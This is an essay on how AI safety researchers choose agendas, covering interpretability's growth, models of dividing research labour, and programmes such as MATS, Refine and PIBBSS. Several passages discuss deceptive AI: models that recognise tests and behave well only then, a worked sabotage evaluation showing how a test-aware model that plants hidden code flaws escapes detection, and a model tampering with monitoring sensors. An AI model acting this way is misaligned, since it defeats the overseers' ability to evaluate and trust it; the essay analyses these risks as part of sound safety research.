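Some critics think interpretability grew for social reasons. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the reasons to work on mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is ..." More seriously, they argued that demand from eager students looking for supervisors had pushed some academics who study language models to embrace the field.

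Some of the growth in mechanistic interpretability may come from researchers relabelling existing work. An academic who has studied the internals of language models for years and now calls the work mechanistic adds to the count of mechanistic interpretability researchers without changing what anyone studies. That academic is not deferring to anyone's opinion of the topic, and neither is a student who chooses it because a supervisor is available.

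Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", according to Transformer. Funders could have had this effect through programmes such as MATS. MATS says that the number of fellows it can take depends on its funding, which depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about that cohort's mentors. If funders liked interpretability, a programme could take more fellows by offering more of it.

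The funding data do not clearly support Hendrycks's claim. The technical grants recorded for the field's largest funder in 2024 went mostly to evaluations. Those grants came after the jump in the winter cohort, so they don't rule out an earlier push from funders, but they weaken the argument that grantmakers in general kept the agenda going.

Jobs may have mattered more than grants. When MATS asked 23 fellows from that winter which employers they wanted at a careers fair, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, thought this reasonable, since so many of them were doing interpretability and Anthropic had an excellent team. A commenter who worked in AI policy suspected that people were drawn to the companies by the research, but also chose that research because they wanted to work there.

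Career considerations aside, defenders of mechanistic interpretability can argue that tests are unreliable when a model can recognise them. Researchers who could read the model's internal computations might find out what it believes even when its answers are false. Arb Research lists two agendas devoted to this, one on extracting a model's knowledge and the other on detecting lies.

New evidence also appeared at about the right time. In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which split the activity of a small language model into thousands of features, many of which people could recognise. Nanda's trainees read it that winter. Anthropic may therefore have drawn people to the agenda, as Hendrycks says, but persuading people with an experiment is quite different from persuading them with grants, and the counts cannot distinguish between the two.

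### What happened when the evidence turned

Anthropic's method is called a sparse autoencoder. It addresses the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one is confusing. The method takes the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at some point, x, and converts it into a much longer list of features, f, almost all of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f. Training minimises the total of two penalties:

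(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the features' strengths)

The first penalty keeps the features faithful to the model's activity, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps most of them switched off. If this works, each remaining feature stands for one thing, such as text in Arabic or a request for something illegal.

Features that people can recognise are encouraging, but they are one of the stand-ins that safety researchers have to rely on. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more practical test, which was to detect harmful requests unlike those in the training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x and flags the request if the total is high enough. The team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had probably invested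 too much in them.

In late 2025 the company went further and announced a change that Transformer described as effectively pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. The team called its new approach pragmatic interpretability, which Arb Research lists as a separate agenda with Nanda among the people involved. These researchers use lightweight tools such as probes on specific safety problems and check their progress on measurable tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model.

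Other researchers had not obviously followed by then. Arb Research's lists cover a year that began four months before the March report and ended eight months after it. They contain 44 papers and posts on sparse coding, the agenda that includes sparse autoencoders, and 33 on reverse engineering, but only 3 on pragmatic interpretability. Papers take months to write, so a change of opinion could take a year or more to show in these counts, and some of the 44 may have been critical of the method.

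Interpretability as a whole has survived the change. MATS was still selecting fellows for interpretability streams in its summer 2026 cohort. Google DeepMind's researchers had mainly changed their method and how they judged success. The graduate's project on detecting lies would fit their pragmatic approach well.

### Signs of herding and signs of merit

Information cascades break easily, so one probably does not explain why researchers kept publishing papers on sparse coding after March 2025. Some presumably had their own evidence that the method works, while others may have had half-finished papers and skills that would be less useful elsewhere.

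Nanda's team changed direction after its own experiments went badly, as researchers should. That is weaker evidence of independent judgement by everyone else. A newcomer who took up sparse autoencoders because Nanda recommended them, and dropped them because Nanda changed his mind, has deferred to him both times. A count of papers would not distinguish this newcomer from someone who had read the results and drawn the same conclusion.

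MATS decided to cut interpretability's share in 2024 while applicants still preferred it. This difference in timing is also weak evidence that newcomers were slow to notice a problem, because MATS wanted a more balanced set of agendas and had not concluded that interpretability was failing.

Outsiders' interest is somewhat better evidence that the agenda has merit. Academics who work on language complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability were reinventing existing methods. If they were right, people with no particular fear of rogue AI had already decided that the internals of language models were worth studying. Their interest supports the broad aim of understanding models from the inside, but not the more ambitious hope of reverse-engineering a model completely, or the claim that this would prevent a catastrophe.

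Interpretability probably became a major agenda because there were good reasons to try it, and grew as fast as it did partly because mentors, jobs and a well-known company all drew people towards it. The explanation for its fast growth is less certain, since Anthropic's 2023 result would also have attracted people who were judging for themselves. It would have been informative to ask interpretability researchers in early 2025, before they saw the results, to predict how sparse autoencoders would do against probes. Those with inside views should have been able to say what result would make them stop.

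### The argument that researchers choose easy problems

An agenda can also grow without researchers copying each other. In December 2024 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most safety researchers choose problems that are easier to work on, like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them in the park.

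His main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob, two newcomers with computer science degrees, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice tries to work out how to make a model reveal what it knows, even when a misleading answer would satisfy its trainers. She learns why this is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth. He soon gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

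The effect compounds quickly. If 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and each year 40 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second continue, about 3 people will remain on the hard problem after three years and 26 on the easy one. Nearly 90 percent of those remaining will work on the easy problem, even if all 100 initially thought the hard one mattered more.

Wentworth accepts that under this model the easy problem could still be the right one to work on. The model explains why an agenda's popularity is poor evidence of its importance, but it does not show that popular agendas are unimportant. He assumes they are unimportant and refers readers to other essays for the arguments.

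He adds a psychological explanation. Carol works on the same problem as Alice and notices that a model might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, can't see where to start, and goes back to something easier. She later finds a justification for the switch, or never needs one because the people around her treat her work as useful. Here other people's opinions do matter, since more critical friends might have asked her why she switched.

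Companies may select in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two safety thinkers, one who believes that racing is incompatible with safety and another whose views leave a little room for racing. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's views. Newcomers to its safety team then learn an approach that the company chose partly for its convenience.

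One case in the staff counts resembles Alice's. McAleese lists ten people working on agent foundations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute until 2024, and five working on advocacy there from 2024 onwards. That left eight people on agent foundations in his count, or 1.3 percent of technical staff. These numbers fit Wentworth's account, but they would also fit if people had left because they no longer thought the theory was important. Asking them which problem they now consider most important would help separate the two explanations.

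A hostile reviewer later replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. This can be true. If a hard problem matters ten times as much as an easier one, but a researcher is a hundred times less likely to make progress on it, she should expect to do ten times as much good on the easier one. The reviewer also cited another commenter, Leo Gao, who pointed out that in many fields most work is predictably poor and a few people do good work anyway. By that standard, AI safety could be healthy even if Wentworth were right about most of its researchers.

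They also disagreed about who enters the field. Wentworth blames recruitment through effective altruism's student groups, which he says bring in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, and would like people with that ability to form a largely separate community. The reviewer said he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. MATS reports that 58 percent of its winter 2023–24 cohort had a master's degree or doctorate or were studying for one. That is more graduate training than Wentworth's description suggests, but he had already said that a doctorate in most technical fields, including machine learning, does not give people the general skills of a physicist.

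Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference Wentworth had praised, was a more sympathetic critic. He agreed that theory was neglected and possibly crucial, but thought it silly to dismiss everything else. He wrote that theory might produce results too late or not at all, and that alarming demonstrations of what models can do probably influence policy far more than long conceptual essays. A second reviewer liked Wentworth's description of people flinching from hard problems, but thought researchers with well-developed curiosity and taste could do great work without aiming directly at the central problem.

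The best answer to Gietelink Oldenziel came from a commenter who agreed that mainstream work was valuable but asked where one more researcher would add the most. By McAleese's count, one more person would enlarge agent foundations by an eighth and interpretability by less than 1 percent. This favours theory for anyone who could make progress on it. If Wentworth is right about how newcomers behave, though, most of those who chose theory for this reason would give up within a few months.

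## Whether a field learns more when its members pursue different approaches

The advice to work where one more researcher would add the most applies well beyond AI safety. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) argued that any science can do better if some of its members pursue the less promising approach. One of his examples is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large, and most geologists rejected the idea. A few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if they were unreasonable at the time.

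### Fifty researchers and two methods

Suppose 50 researchers want a reliable way to catch deceptive models and have two methods to try. A method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p × n/(n + 10), where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff: 0.6 for method A and 0.3 for method B. With ten people, a method has half that chance.

Anyone who asks which method is more likely to work will choose A. If all 50 do so, the chance of success is 0.6 × 50/60, or 50 percent. If 35 work on A and 15 on B, the chances are 47 percent for A and 18 percent for B. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.533 × 0.82), or about 56 percent. No other split gives a higher chance, though an even split gives 55 percent.

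Dividing the group helps because each person added to an approach contributes less than the one before. The fiftieth person on A raises A's chance of success by less than 0.2 percentage points, whereas the first person on B raises the group's chance by about 1.4 points.

Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where a few people achieve almost nothing and progress speeds up as more join. Suppose a group has 50 people and each method needs 20 to reach its full potential. Putting 30 on A and 20 on B would give a 72 percent chance that at least one works, compared with 60 percent if everyone chose A. If each method needs all 50, a 35–15 split gives a 50 percent chance, so the group does better if everyone works on A.

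### How competition for credit can divide the work

Nobody has to plan the division. Kitcher imagined a community of "ruthless egoists" who care only about winning a prize. If each successful method in the first example above earns one prize, and everyone who worked on it is equally likely to win, then each person has a 1 percent chance when all 50 work on A. The first to move to B would have a 2.7 percent chance, so people keep moving until 37 are on A and 13 are on B, when nobody gains by switching. The group's chance of success is then 56 percent, almost exactly the best it can do.

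The philosopher Michael Strevens used this to defend the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, which he argued encourages scientists to divide their labour efficiently. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that Strevens assumes findings will hold up when others repeat the work. The same custom discourages people from repeating it, so mistakes may survive.

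Other philosophers doubt the models themselves. On a research page called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models, the models behaved quite differently. Weisberg and Muldoon then built a model in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches. But *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) argues that this model does not show a benefit from dividing labour either, and that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best strategy.

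Competition for credit probably works less well in AI safety than in Kitcher's example. He assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer, but nobody can yet do this for a safety agenda. Researchers get papers, jobs and references long before anyone knows whether their agenda works, and these may be easier to get in agendas that already have many mentors and employers.

Another problem arises when an approach needs a critical mass of people. If B needs 20 people, someone who moves there alone has about a 0.2 percent chance of the prize, compared with 1.2 percent on A. Nobody wants to go first, although eight people who moved together would all improve their chances slightly. Kitcher's solution is a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once. In AI safety, a mentor with several fellows or a funder who pays for a new team could do the same.

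### How sharing results can lose the better method

Kitcher's solution requires some people to work on what they consider second best. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman looked for conditions under which several methods survive even though everyone works on the one they think best.

He begins with an example of four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Doctors already understand the old treatment, so only trials of the new one can show which is better. The two researchers above 50 percent try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but by bad luck both get mildly disappointing results, an outcome with a probability of 16 percent. After all four share their results, even the most optimistic is down to 46 percent, so nobody tries the treatment again or discovers the mistake. If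 the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have dropped only to about 56 percent and run another trial.

The full model repeats this process:

1. The known method works 50 percent of the time. The new one works either 50.1 or 49.9 percent of the time, and the agents do not know which.
2. Each agent starts with a random degree of confidence in the new method.
3. In each round, each agent uses whichever method seems better to them 1,000 times.
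4. Agents see their own results and their neighbours', and update their confidence by Bayes' rule.
5. The process ends when everyone uses the known method or everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one is better.

Zollman set up the model so that the new method was better, then ran it 10,000 times for each arrangement. Agents in a ring, who saw only two neighbours' results, found the better method more often than agents who saw everyone's. In a later re-run with ten agents, those in the ring found it 97 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for those who saw everyone's results. Zollman also tried every possible network of six agents. In each network, the agents found the better method between 80 and 90 percent of the time, but the average time they took ranged from about 200 rounds to nearly 1,400. The most reliable networks had few links, and the fastest had nearly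 every possible link.

Unlike people in an information cascade, Zollman's agents see the evidence behind their neighbours' choices, and they interpret it correctly. The group goes wrong because a chance run of misleading results reaches everyone at once, and they stop collecting the evidence that would correct the error.

### Whether AI safety is a hard enough problem

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of settings. Sparse networks helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and a very small difference between the methods. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method worked 51 percent of the time, and it vanished at 52.5 percent. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original 50.1 percent, fully connected groups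 were right 99.12 percent of the time and took an average of 20 rounds, while rings were right 100 percent of the time but took an average of 1,977.

The strength of the evidence explains much of this. With a success rate of 50.1 percent, a typical batch of 1,000 trials shifts the confidence of someone who starts at even odds by only about three percentage points, up or down. With a rate of 52.5 percent, an average batch raises that person's confidence above 99 percent.

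The most important question about an AI safety agenda is whether it prevents a catastrophe, and that is very hard to test. In the earlier example, a year without disaster was even weaker evidence than a batch of trials at 50.1 percent. The field has many more than ten researchers, but several agendas have only about a dozen, and a few discouraging results could lead everyone working on one of them to leave it. Narrower questions are much easier to answer. One good experiment can show whether a sparse autoencoder detects harmful requests better than a simple probe, and keeping that result from other groups would only waste their time.

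Zollman's model also fits AI safety badly in two ways. It includes an old treatment whose success rate is already known, but no safety method has a known success rate. And the groups in it go wrong by chance, which more data can correct, whereas safety researchers rely on indirect measures that may mislead everyone in the same direction. If an AI system behaves well because it recognises a test, ten groups using that test will all get the wrong answer whether or not they talk to each other, so they would need different tests.

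Limiting communication could even do harm. Rosenstock and colleagues cite work by Holman and Bruner in which better-connected groups do better when some agents try to sway the others towards their own views. AI companies fund a good deal of safety research and have an interest in its conclusions. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that keep alternatives under study without withholding information, such as having some people keep testing the less promising method, or requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory.

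Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now says that whether more connections help a group form accurate beliefs depends on what the group is trying to learn. Experiments with people have also had mixed results. In one by Mason and colleagues, which Rosenstock and colleagues describe, less connected groups seemed to do better on more difficult searches. This gives some support to Zollman's original idea, but nobody appears to have tested it among AI safety researchers.

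### Evidence from biomedical research

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested whether biology findings from close-knit groups hold up. They collected 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene, and compared them with a large set of experiments in which robots had exposed human cells to thousands of chemicals. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction, which would happen by chance about half the time.

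To study communities, they used 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and consistent results in the automated experiments. They measured whether a few people had written most of the papers on a claim, and how far the papers shared authors, methods and references. The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were 0.36 times those for the least centralised, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.48. If, for example, the least centralised claims replicated 75 percent of the time, the most centralised would do so about 52 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. Even a widely supported claim was about as likely to replicate as one from a single paper if all its support came from a centralised community.

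Pairs of findings that shared an author also agreed more often on the direction of the effect, 98.9 percent of the time compared with 88.9 percent for pairs with no author in common. Colleagues usually agreed with each other even though their claims were less likely to hold up.

This is a comparison between claims, so it does not prove that centralisation causes errors. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, suggested that outside laboratories may prefer to follow up results that hold more generally. James Evans replied that outside laboratories could hardly know in advance which claims were right. Valentin Danchev added that if close-knit groups had just been left with the fragile results, their papers should have contradicted each other more often. These answers are reasonable, but Danchev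 accepted that the findings show only an association.

*Detecting signal from science* (Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2020) later tested the idea on claims about how genes affect one another. A claim was more likely to be correct if several separate communities had studied it, and less likely if one community had done most of the work. The prestige of the journal and the fame of the scientists did not predict whether a claim was correct. Claims in heavily studied areas were more likely to be correct, so having many people work on one question seems to help, provided that they do not all use the same methods and collaborators. For AI safety, this favours having several unconnected groups study whether models hide their aims, as well as spreading people across different questions.

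Fields that stay within one social circle may also lose support suddenly. In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) followed 28,504 biomedical subfields and measured how widely their papers were cited outside the original circle of collaborators. The odds of a sharp fall in citations were 74 percent higher for subfields one standard deviation below the average on this measure than for those one standard deviation above it. However, citations measure attention, which even a sound idea can lose.

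James Evans is an author of all three studies, and the first two rely on the same automated experiments, so by the papers' own standard they should count as fewer than three independent findings. The studies also concern biomedicine, where a robot can check thousands of claims, and AI safety has no comparable way to test its claims. The results are a reason to trust a finding more when an unconnected group has reproduced it by another method, but they are much weaker evidence about how many research agendas a field should have.

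### The case for concentrating

Danchev and colleagues acknowledge that people who collaborate repeatedly are more productive, because they spend less effort on finding information and coordinating. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (Duede and Evans, 2024) argues that scientists who share problems, data and methods come to understand and trust each other's work, and that science needs this to advance. But agreement among scientists who work this closely adds less to certainty.

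A large research agenda can also support shared software, training materials and specialist reviewers that a dozen people could not. Its mistakes may surface sooner because many people use the same methods and notice when they fail. An agenda with only twelve researchers may have nobody free to check a colleague's result.

Diversity of approaches can also last too long. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn that mechanisms that preserve alternatives can do harm by preventing a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. If researchers found a monitoring system that reliably stopped sabotage, they would want companies to adopt it without waiting years for every doubter to be convinced.

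The case for pursuing different approaches is weaker when a field must act quickly. Zollman concluded that well-connected groups do better when speed matters a great deal. Kitcher considered two theories, one of which must be true, and favoured dividing labour between them unless a true theory is unlikely to overcome its current problems or the "utility of immediate action is high".

Suppose the favoured theory has a 60 percent chance of being true. If everyone works on it, the community gains 100 units of value when the theory is true and loses 100 when it is false, for an expected gain of 20. Suppose also that a community that divides its members between theories has a 50 percent chance of discovering which one is true, and otherwise gains nothing. Dividing is then better only if the later discovery is worth more than 40 units, so the community should back the favoured theory if waiting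 would reduce the value below that.

### Time, returns and shared failures

In the example of the 50 researchers, much depends on the time left. If a method's chance of success is p × T/(T + 100), where T is the number of researcher-years spent on it, then having ten years available gives the same figures as before.

| Years left | All 50 on A | 35 on A, 15 on B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 56% |
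| 5 | 43% | 46% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 19% |

If one year is left, everyone should work on method A because it is still so short of effort. But concentrating on A gains only about one percentage point over dividing the group, whereas dividing gains six if ten years are left. Someone who thinks one year and ten years equally likely should therefore divide the group. This could reverse if B needs a critical mass of people, because a small team might then achieve nothing in any of these periods.

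More researchers can make up for less time. With 600 people and one year, putting everyone on A gives 51 percent, while splitting them in the same proportions as before gives 58 percent. The formula exaggerates this effect, since some experiments take months however many people work on them, but it shows that expecting powerful AI soon is not enough to justify concentrating. Researchers also need to know whether the field's largest agenda can still make good use of more people. No one has measured how the benefit of adding people changes as an AI safety agenda grows.

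A field with plenty of time could instead try A first and switch to B if A failed. That works only if people can tell that A has failed. Where feedback is weak, they may continue with A for years, which is a reason to start B early.

The calculations so far assume that the two methods succeed or fail independently. At the other extreme, B might succeed only when A does. The 15 people on B would then add nothing, and the 35–15 split would give 47 percent, worse than the 50 percent from putting everyone on A. With ten years left, that split is worthwhile unless A also succeeds in more than about 81 percent of the cases where B does.

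Two branches of interpretability could easily be that closely linked. Interpretability and AI control are less likely to fail together, because control does not depend on understanding the model. The graduate who chose control for this reason would add something to the field even if she thought interpretability was more promising.

Both agendas would still fail if companies installed neither a lie detector nor a monitoring system. If there were an even chance of that, the figures in the example would halve. Splitting people between the agendas would still be better, with a 28 percent chance of success instead of 25, but no split could raise the chance above 50 percent. To exceed that limit, some people would have to work on getting companies to use what the others build.

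## What has been tried to keep judgement independent

A field can spread its people across several approaches only if some of them can judge research agendas for themselves and some can start new agendas. MATS asks fellows for research plans, Clarke asked people to say who they defer to, and the S-process protects disagreement among funders. Other attempts help newcomers directly, by teaching them to analyse a belief or by giving them a few months to develop an unusual idea.

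### Taking a belief apart

Nanda describes forming an inside view as "zooming in". A person writes down a large claim, splits it into smaller claims that would together support it, and then splits those. He splits the claim that work on catastrophic AI risk is valuable into four parts: human-level AI will probably arrive within 50 years, it will by default want something catastrophic, it will probably succeed, and people can do something today to make that outcome less likely.

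Nanda sets four exercises, each done with a timer for at least five minutes. The newcomer splits a claim that matters to her into smaller ones, summarises something she has read, splits one of the smaller claims further, and lists as many objections as she can to one of them. He advises her to try to understand a view before she evaluates it, and says she understands it if she can state a researcher's position in words the researcher accepts. He thinks a newcomer who can do this for five leading researchers is better placed than one who has confident opinions but only a vague idea of what those researchers think.

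Rohin Shah strongly recommended the exercises but doubted that zooming in is a good way to start, because choosing the right smaller claims is the hard part and a beginner's first two levels will be poor and will change. He thought the method better suited to extending a view someone already has, or to measuring how far they can take that view before they have to defer. He also disagreed with Nanda's advice against shutting oneself away to think, because he had formed his own views by doing roughly that for months, while reading and talking to other students.

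Karnofsky recommends checking far fewer claims in much more depth. In what he calls a minimal-trust investigation, a person stops relying on other people's judgement about one claim and checks it as thoroughly as she can. His main example is whether insecticide-treated bed nets prevent malaria, which he examined by going back to the trials. These investigations take so long that nobody can do many. Their main use is to show a person which sources prove reliable when checked closely, so she can better decide whom to trust about everything else.

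### One question worked through

Suppose the graduate's mentor tells her that an evaluation would reveal whether a new model sabotages its users' code. The evaluation gives the model 200 programming tasks, each with an opportunity to plant a hidden flaw, and a second model checks the results. The graduate first explains the method back to her mentor until he agrees that she has it right. Then she splits his claim into three:

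- 200 tasks are enough to catch a model that sabotages only rarely.
- The checker notices the flaws.
- The model behaves in the test as it would in real work.

She imagines a model that would sabotage one real task in a hundred. If the test produces a visible flaw in a fraction q of tasks, the chance of seeing at least one flaw in 200 tasks is 1 − (1 − q)²⁰⁰.

| What she assumes | q | Chance of catching the model |
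|---|---|---|
| The checker is perfect and the model behaves as usual | 1% | 87% |
| The checker misses 30% of flaws | 0.7% | 75% |
| The model also recognises 90% of the tasks as tests, and behaves well in those | 0.07% | 13% |

If she initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model was this kind of saboteur, a clean result would lower that to 6 percent under the second row's assumptions but only to 18 percent under the third's. She has learned in an afternoon, without any new data, that the number of tasks and the quality of the checker matter much less than whether the model can tell it is being tested.

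She then lists objections while the timer runs. The model might sabotage only important projects, and none of the 200 tasks looks important. The checker might come from the same company and share the model's blind spots.

For a minimal-trust investigation, the graduate would pick the claim about recognising tests, because the most depends on it. A colleague could train ten models to sabotage code, teach five of them to behave whenever they spot a test, and mix all ten with ten ordinary models. The graduate would then run the evaluation without knowing which models were which. If it caught four of the five simple saboteurs and none of the cautious ones, she would have seen for herself that it can miss saboteurs that recognise tests. This would be a better check than asking the model which tasks look like tests, because a model with something to hide could lie.

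That would take weeks, and she would still have to trust someone else about whether a model deliberately trained to sabotage resembles one that came to do so by accident. But she could now say exactly which parts of her view rest on deference.

It is unknown whether such exercises improve people's judgement. One reader of Nanda's post asked whether he had tried them and what had happened, but got no answer in the discussion. Another said they and a friend had started summarising safety approaches the way he suggested. Nanda also taught the method in a workshop and, in his slides, *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, invited people to join discussion groups afterwards as an experiment. He does not appear to have published any results.

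### Refine and its target of new agendas

In 2022 Adam Shimi, a researcher at the London AI company Conjecture, tried to produce new research agendas directly. He complained in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that, in existing programmes, newcomers who learn the field from a mentor also absorb the mentor's way of seeing the problem and then find it hard to explore a very different approach. Newcomers who start alone avoid this but get almost no feedback.

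Shimi's answer was Refine, a three-month incubator that the Long-Term Future Fund paid for. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed the assumptions and weaknesses of each with Shimi, then either developed it or wrote it up and moved on. He acted as a generalist mentor, commenting on any approach without promoting his own. Five established researchers agreed to judge at least some of the results.

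The first cohort ran from August to October 2022 and had five members, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, and two had thought about it a lot on their own. The members also did not start free of the field's assumptions, because the reading list for the weeks before the programme consisted of posts by five of the field's best-known researchers, including Paul Christiano and John Wentworth.

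Shimi wanted Refine to produce people with radically different agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he scored the result zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Together they had published about 25 posts. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

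He blamed the failure partly on recruitment. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so he had no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people ready to work independently, and should have begun with a survey of existing research and a search for holes in it. Participants eventually understood the problem deeply, but so late that much of the earlier mentoring went into translating their ideas into terms relevant to alignment.

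Shimi did not run a second cohort. He had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because he thought it left the hard question of what would solve alignment to someone else. He preferred to work on that question himself, and thought MATS was training researchers well.

His score is honest, but it is weak evidence about whether the idea works. New agendas are rare, so one success in every ten participants would be an excellent rate for a programme like Refine. At that rate it would still score zero out of five 59 percent of the time, and even at three in ten it would do so 17 percent of the time. Three months is also early to judge. One participant, Gietelink Oldenziel, later helped organise ILIAD, and another, Linda Linsefors, was mentoring at a new theory programme in 2026. Refine may have had more effect through what its members built for others than through their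 own agendas, though the two of them might have done this work without it.

### PIBBSS and researchers from other fields

The PIBBSS fellowship also gives newcomers a mentor, but it recruits people trained in other subjects, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics and philosophy. It pairs them with alignment researchers for about three months. A neuroscientist who hears that a network stores its beliefs in a certain form can compare this with what she knows about brains, whereas a new graduate has to accept or reject it without that comparison. Her agreement is also stronger evidence for the claim if her errors are less correlated with those of people already in the field.

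The first fellowship, in summer 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. PIBBSS judged afterwards that six to ten fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that the programme had made a real difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought it was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. The main failure was that fellows wrote up too little of their progress. Those with academic careers tended to aim for journal articles, which take longer than forum posts, so other researchers had little to criticise. Fellows with little research experience struggled more, and few people applied from law, political theory or institutional economics.

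In 2023 PIBBSS took 18 fellows, who averaged about three years more research experience than earlier fellows. Each had to write three reports, and the programme ended with public talks. The organisers were considerably more excited by the research than they had been before. According to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on that year, a handful of fellows worked without a mentor, and this "essentially worked well". PIBBSS had allowed it only for people with a promising plan and evidence that they could work alone, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary newcomer would do without a mentor.

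Some of the work would have been unlikely to come from an established stream. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wrote a paper on using liability law to make AI developers pay for the catastrophic risks they create. In 2024 Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, showed that the features sparse autoencoders find do not occur independently of one another, which challenged a basic assumption about the method. In a funding request for its longer-term researchers, PIBBSS also cited work by Adam Shai and colleagues on how language models represent their uncertainty, which was then the year's most upvoted research post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. These are the best cases, chosen by PIBBSS, which wanted credit for them, and upvotes measure interest within the community that it was meant to broaden.

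The programme has also moved towards the mainstream as it has grown. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 reported more finished papers and more work on current AI systems, but promised a better balance of technical and theoretical work in future. Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. Closer contact with other safety researchers in a shared London office may have both improved the work and narrowed its range.

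The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS. It ran again in London in summer 2026, and a first cohort of about 20 was due to start in Cape Town in November. PIBBSS reports more than 73 alumni and now lists linguistics, media studies and the humanities among the fields it wants fellows from. These are close to the fields Shimi had failed to reach.

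### A residency that became a course, and a company that looks for neglected ideas

In January 2026 PIBBSS and Iliad, an organisation for mathematical work on alignment, began a six-week residency in London for researchers in mathematics, physics and theoretical computer science. According to PIBBSS's call for applications, residents would work with a mentor and finish with a research proposal, and Iliad would help them submit it to outside funders for another 6 to 24 months of support. The call listed 35 possible research directions and left many of them for residents to develop.

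The residency did not continue in that form. Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* describes two programmes that grew out of the pilot, a month-long course with 20 daily modules and a three-month fellowship under a mentor. This is much closer to the usual path of a bootcamp followed by a mentored project, though with more mathematics. Iliad may have found, as Shimi did, that even strong mathematicians need to learn the field before they can propose something useful. It does not appear to have published how many residents won funding, so outsiders can't tell whether the original plan failed. Demand was strong enough for Iliad to add three more fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December 2026.

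AE Studio, a software consultancy, uses its own staff to look for overlooked ideas. *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (Berg, 2023) explains that the company first planned to spend its consulting profits on brain-computer interfaces, which might make people better at solving problems like alignment. As its AI timelines shortened, it moved towards working on alignment directly. An entry in Arb Research's Shallow Review, also titled *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, estimates that about 15 full-time staff work with theorists who need engineers and build prototypes of their ideas. They favour methods that would make a model both safer and more capable, because companies would want to use them. One project, on "self-other overlap", tries to make a model more honest by training it to represent itself and others in similar ways.

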